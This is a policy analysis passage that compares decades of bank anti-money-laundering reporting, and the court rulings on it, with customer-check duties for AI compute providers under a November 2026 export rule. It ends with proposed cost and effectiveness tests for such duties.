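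Some customers would be refused service. A provider will take the time to check a customer whose contract is worth $13 million a year, roughly the price of renting 758 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. When a customer spends $200 a month, the cheapest way to comply is to refuse them if there is any doubt about their documents. The November 2026 rule restricts Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China, and an operator may decide that a small order from a start-up in Beirut is not worth its time. The coalition also expected the 2024 checks to drive privacy-minded users to foreign providers or away from services that protect them, such as virtual private networks, and expected this to do the most harm to people under repressive governments.

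Customer checks can require companies to reveal information they want to keep private. According to the coalition, cloud providers rarely ask who a customer's beneficial owners are, and many companies regard the answer as commercially sensitive. The proposal could also have obliged a reseller to share its customer list, which may be its most valuable asset, with the company whose servers it resells. That company could then have approached the customers directly. The November 2026 rule creates a similar problem for operators. They have to tell a chip supplier about their customers, and some suppliers rent out computing power themselves.

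Egan and Heim argue that oversight through the cloud needs no sacrifice of privacy, because the provider already has the usage data. That argument holds only while the data stay with the provider, and it doesn't cover the directors' home addresses and identity numbers that their scheme would add. A rival who learned from a report that a developer had booked 10,000 chips from March to June could make a good guess at when its next model would come out. Nearly every entry in a government register of such bookings would be worth stealing, even though the register would be tiny compared with FinCEN's database.

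An operator could reduce the exposure by paying an independent auditor to examine its customers' ownership and tell the chip supplier only whether they stay under the limit, without naming them. BIS would have to decide whether this satisfies an exporter's duty, and it is taking comments on the rule until January 2027.

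## How courts have judged bank reporting

Some of the firms and customers who bear these costs have challenged the reporting duties in court. Judges in the United States and Europe have upheld some duties and struck down others, but have seldom asked whether the reports reduce crime.

### Why American bank records have little protection

In June 1972, as the first regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act were taking effect, a California bank, its trade association, the American Civil Liberties Union and several customers sued to stop them. They relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A trial court struck down the domestic cash reports because the Act would have let the Treasury demand the details of almost any payment. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and rejected every other challenge,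 by six votes to three.

The Court considered only the regulations the Treasury had written. It held that making a bank keep records was not a seizure, because the bank was a party to the payments and the government could see the records only through a subpoena or other legal process. Reports go to the government without such process, so they were harder to justify. The Court accepted them because they covered "abnormally large" cash transactions, required limited information and rested on a "tenable" judgment by Congress about how criminals use cash. It said the banks' argument about cost did not "warrant extended treatment". The customers could not challenge the domestic reports, because none had claimed to have made cash transactions above $10,000.

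Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the majority but wrote that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. With the three dissenters, five of the nine justices had doubts about extending the reports. Inflation has since cut the threshold's real value to about an eighth of what it was in 1972, so banks now report many transactions that the Court would hardly have called abnormally large.

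*United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned government demands for bank records. Firemen had found an illegal still in a Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller rented, and Treasury agents sent subpoenas to his two banks. The banks handed over his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, but the Court held that he had no right to object. It reasoned that the papers were the banks' business records, and that a person who reveals his affairs to someone else takes the risk that the other will pass them to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

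The two rulings leave a customer with almost no point at which to object. Justice Marshall, who dissented in both cases, complained that the Court had told customers in 1974 that their challenge came too early and was now telling Miller that his came too late. Congress restored some protection in 1978 by requiring federal agencies, in most cases, to notify customers before obtaining their bank records. That law does not cover CTRs or SARs, so it would not help the restaurant owner.

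### A $200 threshold at the border

Because the Fourth Amendment offers little protection here, the businesses that sued over FinCEN's 2025 border order also relied heavily on administrative law. Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego shop that cashes cheques and sends money transfers, had never handled more than $10,000 in cash at once, so it had never filed a currency transaction report. When the order cut the threshold to $200, the shop had to file one for at least 99% of its transactions. The shop, which usually has one person on duty, estimated that at 25 minutes a form this would add 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day.

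That estimate seems to count only the cheques. If the shop filed a form for each of the 2,200 or more transactions it handles in a month, the work would take about 30 hours a day. Even with software that cut the time to four minutes a form, it would take nearly five hours a day. In the one week before a judge intervened, the shop lost more than half of the customers to whom the owner explained the rule. A competitor outside the area the rule covered was a five-minute drive away.

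In *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (July 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to uphold a preliminary injunction, which suspends a FinCEN order in the San Diego area while the case continues. The majority thought FinCEN had probably issued a general rule but called it an order, and should have invited public comment first. It also thought the agency had probably acted arbitrarily, because nothing showed that it had considered the cost of compliance. The government's only evidence was a heavily redacted memo with editing marks, blank approval dates and a date of "March XX" that its lawyer could not explain to the trial judge.

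The majority weighed the threat to the shop against the government's "speculative assertions" that the order would make the public safer, and noted that FinCEN itself expected only that the data might be useful later. It did not rule on the Fourth Amendment. The dissenting judge thought the shop had not shown that the order would cause it irreparable harm.

A Texas judge had already gone further. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the order probably breached the Fourth Amendment as well. Judge Biery did not believe that a cartel would launder millions of dollars in steps of $200. He also could not see why a large number of $10,000 reports in a zip code implied anything about the $200 transactions there. FinCEN's data make its choice of places look even odder. One zip code on its list had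 25 CTRs for 56,712 residents, and another had 2,414 for 16,425, a rate more than 300 times as high. (FinCEN included the first because it has two important border crossings.)

FinCEN chose $200 because cartels split their payments to avoid currency transaction reports. This is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold, but a limit of a few thousand dollars would presumably catch most split payments. The Fourth Amendment finding is harder to reconcile with *Shultz*, unless a court relies on that opinion's phrase "abnormally large", which doesn't describe a $200 transaction.

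The Texas case is now before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. At the hearing in November 2025, one of its judges suggested that the choice of zip codes was "random", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). The court had not ruled by early September 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that represents businesses in these cases, and seems not to have ruled since. A second Texas judge adopted Biery's reasoning in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Both Texas injunctions protect only the businesses that sued.

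An Arizona business filed another suit in April 2026 against a later version of the order, according to Orrick's *Money services business challenges FinCEN's southwest border reporting order* (2026). FinCEN's current order leaves out Arizona and California, so the Texas dispute matters most in practice.

### Homes bought without a mortgage

Another FinCEN rule, in force from December 2025, made settlement agents and similar firms report almost every mortgage-free home sale to a company or trust, nationwide and at any price. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and estimated the first-year cost at $428 million to $690 million, or about $680 a report.

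The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down nationwide in March 2026, in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*. The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury require reports of "any suspicious transaction", and FinCEN argued that these sales were suspicious as a class. Its main statistic was that about 42% of the purchases reported under earlier orders, which covered expensive homes in selected cities, involved a person or company that was already the subject of a SAR.

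The judge found this unpersuasive, partly because FinCEN had picked the places and prices, and partly because banks might file SARs too readily out of caution. If banks do file too readily, they have weakened FinCEN's evidence. The 42% would be a real warning sign if far fewer of the buyers who took out mortgages on similar homes had SARs filed on them, but the opinion gives no figure for those buyers.

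A federal judge in Florida had upheld the same rule a month earlier. FinCEN appealed the Texas decision to the Fifth Circuit on 11 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the law behind the American ownership register, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*, but such a refusal sets no precedent.

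### Two European rulings

European courts apply the proportionality test directly to reporting. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, challenged rules requiring French lawyers to report suspicions about their clients. He argued that the rules breached professional secrecy and that "suspicion" was undefined. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the duty to report interfered with the right to respect for private life, and that exchanges between lawyers and clients deserve extra protection. But it unanimously found no violation, and thought lawyers could be expected to understand an ordinary word like "suspicion".

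The court found the French rules proportionate for two reasons. First, the reporting duty applied when lawyers helped with certain transactions, such as buying property or managing a client's money, but not when they defended clients in court or, normally, when they gave legal advice. Second, lawyers sent their reports to the head of their bar, who was bound by the same duty of secrecy and passed a report to the financial intelligence unit only if it met the legal conditions.

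In November 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on public access to registers of company owners. A 2018 directive had opened the registers to any member of the public. Before that, people had to show a legitimate interest. A businessman whom the court called WM and a company called Sovim objected to Luxembourg's register, partly because they feared that publishing owners' details could expose them to fraud or kidnapping.

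The court accepted the aim, and accepted that openness could help to prevent laundering. It still held public access invalid, because an unlimited number of people could learn about someone's investments for reasons unrelated to crime, and could copy and keep what they found. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify opening the register to everyone, and that journalists and campaigners working on laundering had such an interest anyway. (The EU has since legislated to give them access on that basis.)

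The two measures differed mainly in who would see the information. French lawyers reported in confidence, through someone who had to check each report, while the registers made owners' details public.

### How much proof the judges wanted

None of these courts required evidence that reporting reduces crime. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress in *Shultz*. In *Miller* the question could not arise, because the customer had no right that the government needed to justify limiting. The Strasbourg court relied on the general importance of fighting money laundering and did not ask how many launderers lawyers' reports had exposed. American judges have recently demanded more, but only evidence that FinCEN had considered the cost, or that the transactions it picked were suspicious.

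The EU court came closest to asking about results. It accepted that public access would help, but found the gain over the earlier, narrower access too small to justify the extra intrusion. A similar test would suit the CTR threshold, since GAO's figures give some idea of what investigators would lose if it were raised.

Courts have good reason to defer, because a court that demanded proof of an effect on crime would have to strike down much of the criminal law. But this deference means that a ruling upholding a reporting regime is not evidence that the regime works. The Supreme Court decided *Shultz* when regulators were barely enforcing the duty to report. The rulings against FinCEN are not evidence that reporting fails, either. A judge halted the border order in San Diego after about a week, before anyone could know whether the reports would catch a launderer.

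### What this means for compute

In 1979 the Supreme Court also applied the third-party doctrine to the telephone numbers people dial. A cloud customer's name, bills and chip-hours are business records of the provider in much the same way. Corporate customers are in an even weaker position than the restaurant owner, because *Shultz* relied on an older ruling that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

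The doctrine is much less secure for what customers store and run. In *Miller* the Court distinguished cheques from confidential communications, and a developer's code, data and model weights are more like confidential communications. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court also refused to extend the doctrine to records of where a person's phone had been. Courts would therefore probably uphold a duty to report billing data, but they might well strike down a duty to inspect customers' work. Egan and Heim's scheme is legally safer because providers do not read customers' code or data.

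Other parts of *Shultz* depend more on facts about banks. The Court said banks were parties to the payments they had to record, not bystanders. A compute provider is a party to the rental, but not to whatever the customer does with the chips. The Court also treated some of the duties as a condition of federal deposit insurance, and compute providers receive nothing comparable. The phrase "abnormally large" would fit a report on a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but not the identity checks Commerce proposed in 2024, which would cover a foreign student renting one server.

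A compute rule could also fail for the same reasons as the border order, depending on its legal basis. Commerce published a cost estimate and invited comments on its 2024 proposal. The November 2026 rule, however, took effect before the comment period ended, and BIS announced it without a cost estimate. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the statute that the San Diego shop relied on, including review for arbitrariness. An exporter could still argue, as the title company did in *Flowers*, that the agency had exceeded its powers, though courts tend to review that claim more narrowly when the statute does not apply.

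In Europe, the Luxembourg ruling would protect the owners of a company customer, since the court was concerned with owners' private lives. A public list of large compute customers that named their owners would probably fail for the same reason as the registers. A confidential report to one regulator would be much like the French lawyers' duty, and easier to defend, because a cloud provider's promise of confidentiality doesn't have the special protection that lawyers' confidentiality has.

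## What carries over from banks to compute providers

Courts would probably let a government make compute providers report their largest customers, but the requirement could still be useless. How far the evidence on banks applies depends on how closely renting out chips resembles banking and on the government's aim. Several features of compute make it easier to keep computing power away from Chinese companies but harder to find a developer who is building something dangerous.

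### Cash and compute compared

FinCEN has about 335,000 registered filers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. American technology companies own most of them, and only a minority contain AI chips. Officials could read every report from an industry that small, which is an advantage over bank reporting.

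The advantage shrinks under the November 2026 rule because its threshold is low. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 758 chips that trigger the rule need roughly one megawatt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A site a tenth of that size could now breach the rule.

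A small industry is also harder to supervise in one respect, because the few companies that would report understand the technology far better than the officials who would check on them. Egan and Heim warn that officials might miss non-compliance or come to depend on the industry's view of what is reasonable, and they recommend bringing in outside experts.

Launderers are rare among bank customers, so most bank alerts are false. Restricted companies are probably much more common among the customers of some Asian data centres, while nobody knows how rare dangerous developers are. A bank also eventually learns that some of its customers were criminals, and can compare their accounts with the rest. A compute provider that has never had a dangerous customer cannot make that comparison, so its "high-risk" profile would remain a guess.

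Compute is more directly tied to the harm than cash is. A large deposit may come from crime, but most come from restaurants and shops. A developer needs compute to make a model, and a provider can stop the training by switching off the chips. The BIS rule measures almost the same thing that BIS wants to deny, so this difference strongly favours the rule.

The link between compute use and harm is looser when the concern is dangerous models. Most very large training runs produce commercial products, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They would leave these models to other safeguards, because a compute threshold low enough to cover them would produce too much information to be useful.

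A launderer whom a bank turns away can use cash, false invoices or a less careful bank. Large computing clusters are harder to hide because they need a building, a power supply and thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. National Law Review describes three ways a Chinese company could get computing power that it could not buy: renting chips abroad, having someone divert them through a third country, or designing its own and paying a foreign factory to make them. The November rule tightens restrictions on all three at once, whereas Congress took until 1994 to make money services businesses register. The restriction on foreign manufacturing also affects companies it isn't aimed at. Holland & Knight note that chip designers based in Israel will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

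Some routes remain open, including data centres inside the United States and unconnected operators who each stay below the threshold. BIS opened another in January 2026, when it moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a Chinese company with a licence could buy the kind of chip that the November rule makes difficult to rent.

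Compute has no equivalent of FATF, and Egan and Heim feared that if the United States acted alone, privacy-conscious customers would move to countries with lighter rules. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to the chips in any foreign data centre, whoever owns it. Washington can also withhold the chips, which is a stronger threat than FATF's public list. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. It also reports that Malaysia will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would let officials check what operators tell them.

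Bank reports cover many crimes, most of which do limited damage individually. Compute policy is partly about events that may never happen but could be enormously harmful, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. That justifies spending more on each report, and it also makes late reports much less useful. Police can use a five-year-old currency transaction report to trace a drug dealer's money, and a court can still confiscate his flat, but nobody can recall a model once someone has copied its weights.

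Officials would therefore have to read a compute report and act on it before the training finished. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, the customer reaches half the threshold on day 59 and crosses it on day 117. If reaching the halfway point triggered a report, and the provider took the 15 days that Commerce proposed in 2024 to file it, officials would have about six weeks to act before the customer crossed the threshold.

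Governments have never measured the effect of bank reporting on crime, but they have occasionally learned how much the system missed. In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret foreign accounts. More than 100,000 came forward under this and related schemes and paid over $11 billion, according to Judge and Kashyap. The violations that BIS has asked companies to disclose, and the licence applications that existing data centres must make by 17 February 2027, could similarly give it a first rough count of how much computing power restricted companies rent abroad. Repeating the count would show whether the amount had fallen.

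There is no count of the disasters that a rule prevents. In this respect, a duty on compute providers aimed at dangerous models would be even harder to evaluate than the bank regime, because drug dealing and fraud happen often enough for researchers to look for a trend.

### Sanctions screening as the closer precedent

Most bank reporting gives investigators information and lets the transaction go ahead, whereas the November 2026 rule can stop a shipment. Sanctions screening is the part of bank compliance that works this way. Banks compare customers and payments with lists from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and block or reject the matches. Neither sanctions nor chip licences depend on an investigator opening a file, so the criticism that agencies open few CTRs does not apply to them.

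Judge and Kashyap give the most favourable evidence on how well this works. Banks use many of the same compliance systems to enforce sanctions as to prevent money laundering, which probably helped them act quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By March 2023, a task force of the United States, the EU and other governments had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets.

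FinCEN also reviewed 7,000 bank reports in 2022 and found 454, or about 6%, with transactions linked to oligarchs, senior officials or sanctioned people. Most of those 454 cited recent FinCEN guidance. This suggests that banks file more usable reports when the government tells them specifically what to look for, although the 6% figure depends on how FinCEN chose the 7,000 reports.

Judge and Kashyap nevertheless say that the overall efficacy of the sanctions "remains uncertain". The $58 billion has the same weakness as the interdiction rate, because nobody knows how much sanctioned Russians had or moved before the banks looked. It also measures how much was frozen, not whether the war became harder to fund. For everyday screening, the only accuracy figure in the bank survey described earlier was a median of one true match in 2.5 million. This measures how much checking banks do for each hit.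 The miss rate would be more useful, but banks do not normally publish it.

Some failures have been deliberate. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It did this partly by leaving their names out of payment messages. A data centre operator that earns most of its income from one Chinese customer would face a similar temptation.

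The November rule is also harder to apply than a sanctions list. Software can compare names with a list, though it may raise many false alarms. BIS has published no list of restricted data-centre customers, so the operator has to find out where each customer's ultimate parent is based. The nearest sanctions duty is OFAC's rule that a company is blocked if blocked people together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed. Both duties depend on ownership information, which banks and company agents were bad at collecting in the shell-company experiments.

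*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS by Heim and Egan (2023), recommended an approach closer to ordinary sanctions. It would bar companies on the Entity List from renting large amounts of compute and leave other Chinese customers alone, at least until officials identified a significant danger. Checking customers against a list costs much less, but a list is easier to evade because a listed company can set up a new subsidiary in days. BIS could still move towards a list because, according to WilmerHale, the rule lets it notify companies individually that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations.

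Heim and Egan also compared what officials can control when a company buys a chip and when it rents one. The last column adds the November rule, which regulates rentals by regulating sales.

| What officials want to control | Sale of a chip | Rental from a provider | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Yes, if the provider checks its customers | Restricted countries, through checks on customers' ownership |
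| User | First buyer only | Yes, with continuing identity checks | As far as the operator's own checks go |
| Use | No | Partly, since the amount of compute hints at the purpose | Only the amount, apart from the exclusion for recommender systems |
| Later changes | No | Yes, the provider can cut the customer off | The operator must apply for a licence, but BIS cannot switch off the chips |

A bank screens every payment, so it can still stop a customer it missed the first time. A chip seller can refuse a customer only before delivery, and after that compliance depends on the operator's honesty and fear of losing future shipments.

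### Who should have to prove what

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department in 2024 that there was "zero substantial evidence" that the proposed identity checks would prevent misuse of American infrastructure. It recommended technical measures that detect and block attacks, rather than what it called passive collection of personal information.

The history of bank reporting gives this argument more support than the coalition did. Governments have had more than fifty years and legal access to almost any bank's files, and they still cannot say whether reporting reduces crime. Banks' duties have grown anyway, in what Judge and Kashyap call "a largely one-way ratchet", because gaps in the rules usually led to more rules. If rules for compute providers grew the same way, the best time to ask for evidence would be before they took effect, because afterwards agencies and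 compliance departments would have reasons to keep them.

This objection seems right about checks on every foreign customer, but less convincing against compute duties in general. An untried duty has no record of results, and a government that waited for proof about a rare disaster would wait until after the disaster. It would be reasonable to require officials to show beforehand that a check finds what it is meant to find, which they can test cheaply.

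Egan and Heim are the main proponents of the view that banks' track record does not carry over to compute providers. They argue that a compute scheme would avoid the usual criticism that bank checks are costly, because it would affect only a few large customers and providers already meter their use. For smaller users, they proposed that providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute customers in each region had bought. Officials could then notice a sudden rise in demand from China without collecting customers' names.

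The argument depends on the scheme staying small. American firms filed just over 60,000 SARs in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap, and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, about eighty times as many. Egan and Heim themselves expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, and so to bring more developers under the scheme. If officials do not raise the threshold, the concentration the argument relies on will gradually disappear.

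Metering also addresses only one of the banks' problems. A bill shows how much a customer used and who paid, but not who owns the customer, so a Singapore subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen looks like any other Singapore company. Someone who accepts Egan and Heim's argument for a high threshold could consistently oppose the November rule, which starts far lower and relies mostly on ownership.

The bank duties can also be assessed one by one. Judge and Kashyap do something like this for banking. They want better design and a fresh review of the whole system, and do not propose repeal. They also say there is "no doubt" that the regime helps to deter crime, which goes beyond what anyone has measured. On this duty-by-duty view, critics and defenders both make the mistake of treating a set of duties with quite different records as one policy.

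The most useful bank duty to copy is probably record-keeping. Investigators mostly search bank data for a suspect they already have, so officials would get much of the same benefit if providers kept ownership and usage records for their largest customers and handed them over on request. This would not require a central database that could leak. Adding up a customer's use across linked sites is also worth copying, since it makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting that use. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, as Congress has done for money laundering. This is promising because employees may know that a customer lied about its purpose even when nothing in the provider's bills looks odd, but nobody has tested it for compute.

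Other duties have a worse record. Requiring banks to report vaguely defined suspicions, and penalizing them only for failing to report, encourages them to file too many reports. A fixed reporting threshold also goes out of date. The ban on telling customers about a suspicious activity report makes sense when a launderer could empty his account overnight, but a compute provider with twenty large customers would usually learn more by asking them what they are doing.

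Giving compute providers the same duties as banks may achieve very little without similar supervision. Money services businesses have had much the same duties as banks for decades, but the IRS examines them, and Judge and Kashyap cite reports that its supervision is far from effective. Banks, which have their own regulators, seem to comply better. BIS has only a small number of officers abroad and expects chip sellers to question the data centres, but sellers want to make the sale, so they are a poor substitute for bank examiners.

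Some duties work only together, which is a weakness of choosing them one by one. A report above a threshold is useless if the provider has not checked the customer's name, and it is hard to tell how much the check, the report and the examiner each contribute to the value of a bank record. Apart from the evidence on shell companies, the choice of duties therefore rests more on judgment than on experiments.

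### A break-even sum

Since nobody can measure the benefit of preventing a disaster, one can ask how large it would have to be. Suppose a compute rule costs $100 million a year, which is within the range that Commerce estimated for its 2024 proposal. Suppose also that without the rule there is a 1% chance each year of a harm that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. The rule pays for itself if it reduces that by $100 million, so it must cut the chance by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. In general:

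**cut needed = yearly cost ÷ (yearly chance × size of harm)**

A one-tenth cut sounds achievable. But the answer changes in proportion to the chance and the harm, and nobody knows either.

| Yearly chance without the rule | Size of harm | Expected yearly loss | Cut needed to justify $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
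| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million | Impossible |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion | 10% |

Informed people could defend any of these rows. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses and fires, but there are no such records for AI disasters on this scale. The last row is a particular problem because anyone can get a failing rule to pass the calculation by assuming a larger harm, even if the rule is worthless.

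The size of the reduction is as uncertain as the chance of harm, and the rule can only reduce danger that involves the compute it covers. If a quarter of the danger came from models that developers trained on large rented clusters, the rule would have to reduce that quarter by 40% to reduce the total by 10%. If less than a tenth came from those models, even a perfect rule would cost more than it saved in the original example. Some of the danger comes from developers who own their chips and from small specialised models, which makes the share from large rented clusters smaller.

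Experience would not correct a mistake in these numbers. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, there is a 90% probability that ten years pass without one. If the rule cuts the yearly chance to 0.9%, that probability rises only to 91%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the rule had worked.

The calculation is much more useful for comparing two rules, because the unknown chance of disaster cancels out. At the prices assumed earlier, investigating 50 very large customers a year would cost $5 million, while wider duties might cost $100 million. The wider duties would have to reduce the danger twenty times as much to be equally good value, whether the yearly chance of disaster is 10% or 0.01%. If most of the danger comes from the largest clusters, checks on thousands of small customers seem unlikely to achieve that.

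### What officials would have to show

The proportionality test can turn all this into conditions. At the first step, officials need an aim narrow enough that they could fail to achieve it. "Protecting national security" is a legitimate aim, but no result could show that they had failed. BIS could measure progress on a narrower aim, such as "reducing the computing power that restricted companies rent from foreign data centres". Judge and Kashyap explain that AML serves so many aims, with such different costs, that nobody can say what the best achievable outcome would be. Compute rules could easily develop the same problem. Egan and Heim present customer checks as a flexible foundation that a government could later use to enforce other rules, such as cybersecurity standards for developers. That would be convenient, but each new purpose should have its own justification.

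To establish suitability, officials have to show that the check detects the right customers. BIS could test this as the shell-company experiments did, by approaching data centres as invented customers. Some would have a Chinese parent that a simple question would reveal, and others would hide it behind a Singapore subsidiary and a nominee director. A hundred test customers would measure the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. For a duty aimed at dangerous models, providers could first apply the draft high-risk profile to the previous year's customers, without reporting anyone. If the profile flagged half of them, or missed a developer already known to officials as a concern, officials could rewrite it before it became law.

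At the necessity step, the alternatives include a higher threshold, a list of named companies, an independent auditor and Heim and Egan's regional totals. BIS will soon have some of the data needed to compare them. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. If the licence applications due in February show that restricted companies rent nearly all their compute at data centres that provide them with more than that amount, BIS could more than double its threshold and miss very little of that compute. A named list would be enough if a few companies accounted for most of the demand.

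A balanced assessment needs a cost estimate, which the November rule still lacks. Compliance spending is easy to estimate, but de-risking is harder. The same experiment could measure de-risking directly by including harmless companies, some with Chinese-sounding names, and counting how many operators refuse them or never reply. Researchers wouldn't have to reconstruct it years later.

The pass marks in the table are examples. Officials may have good reasons to choose different ones, but they should publish their pass marks before the results come in.

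| Step | What to measure | Result that should lead officials to change or drop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Compute that restricted companies rent abroad, counted every year | No fall after three years |
| Suitability | Share of disguised test customers whose parent the operator finds | Less than half |
| Necessity | Share of that compute that a higher threshold or a named list would also cover | More than 90% |
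| Balance | Compliance costs, and refusals of harmless test customers compared with a control group | Costs several times the estimate, or clearly more refusals |

A fall in rented compute would not prove that the rule had worked, since Chinese companies might be buying more H200s under licence or using more Chinese-made chips. BIS should publish figures for licensed sales alongside those for rented compute. A comparison with places where the rule does not apply, such as data centres in Virginia, might show whether customers had just moved there.

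Someone also has to collect the figures. Congress demanded statistics on bank reports, but when agencies failed to supply them, the reporting duties continued. Egan and Heim recommend regular evaluation of a compute scheme and suggest a federal advisory council to help keep it up to date, but agencies can easily ignore advice. If the rule expired after a fixed time, as FinCEN's border orders do, BIS could make renewal conditional on publishing the figures, so the rule would lapse if BIS failed to collect them.
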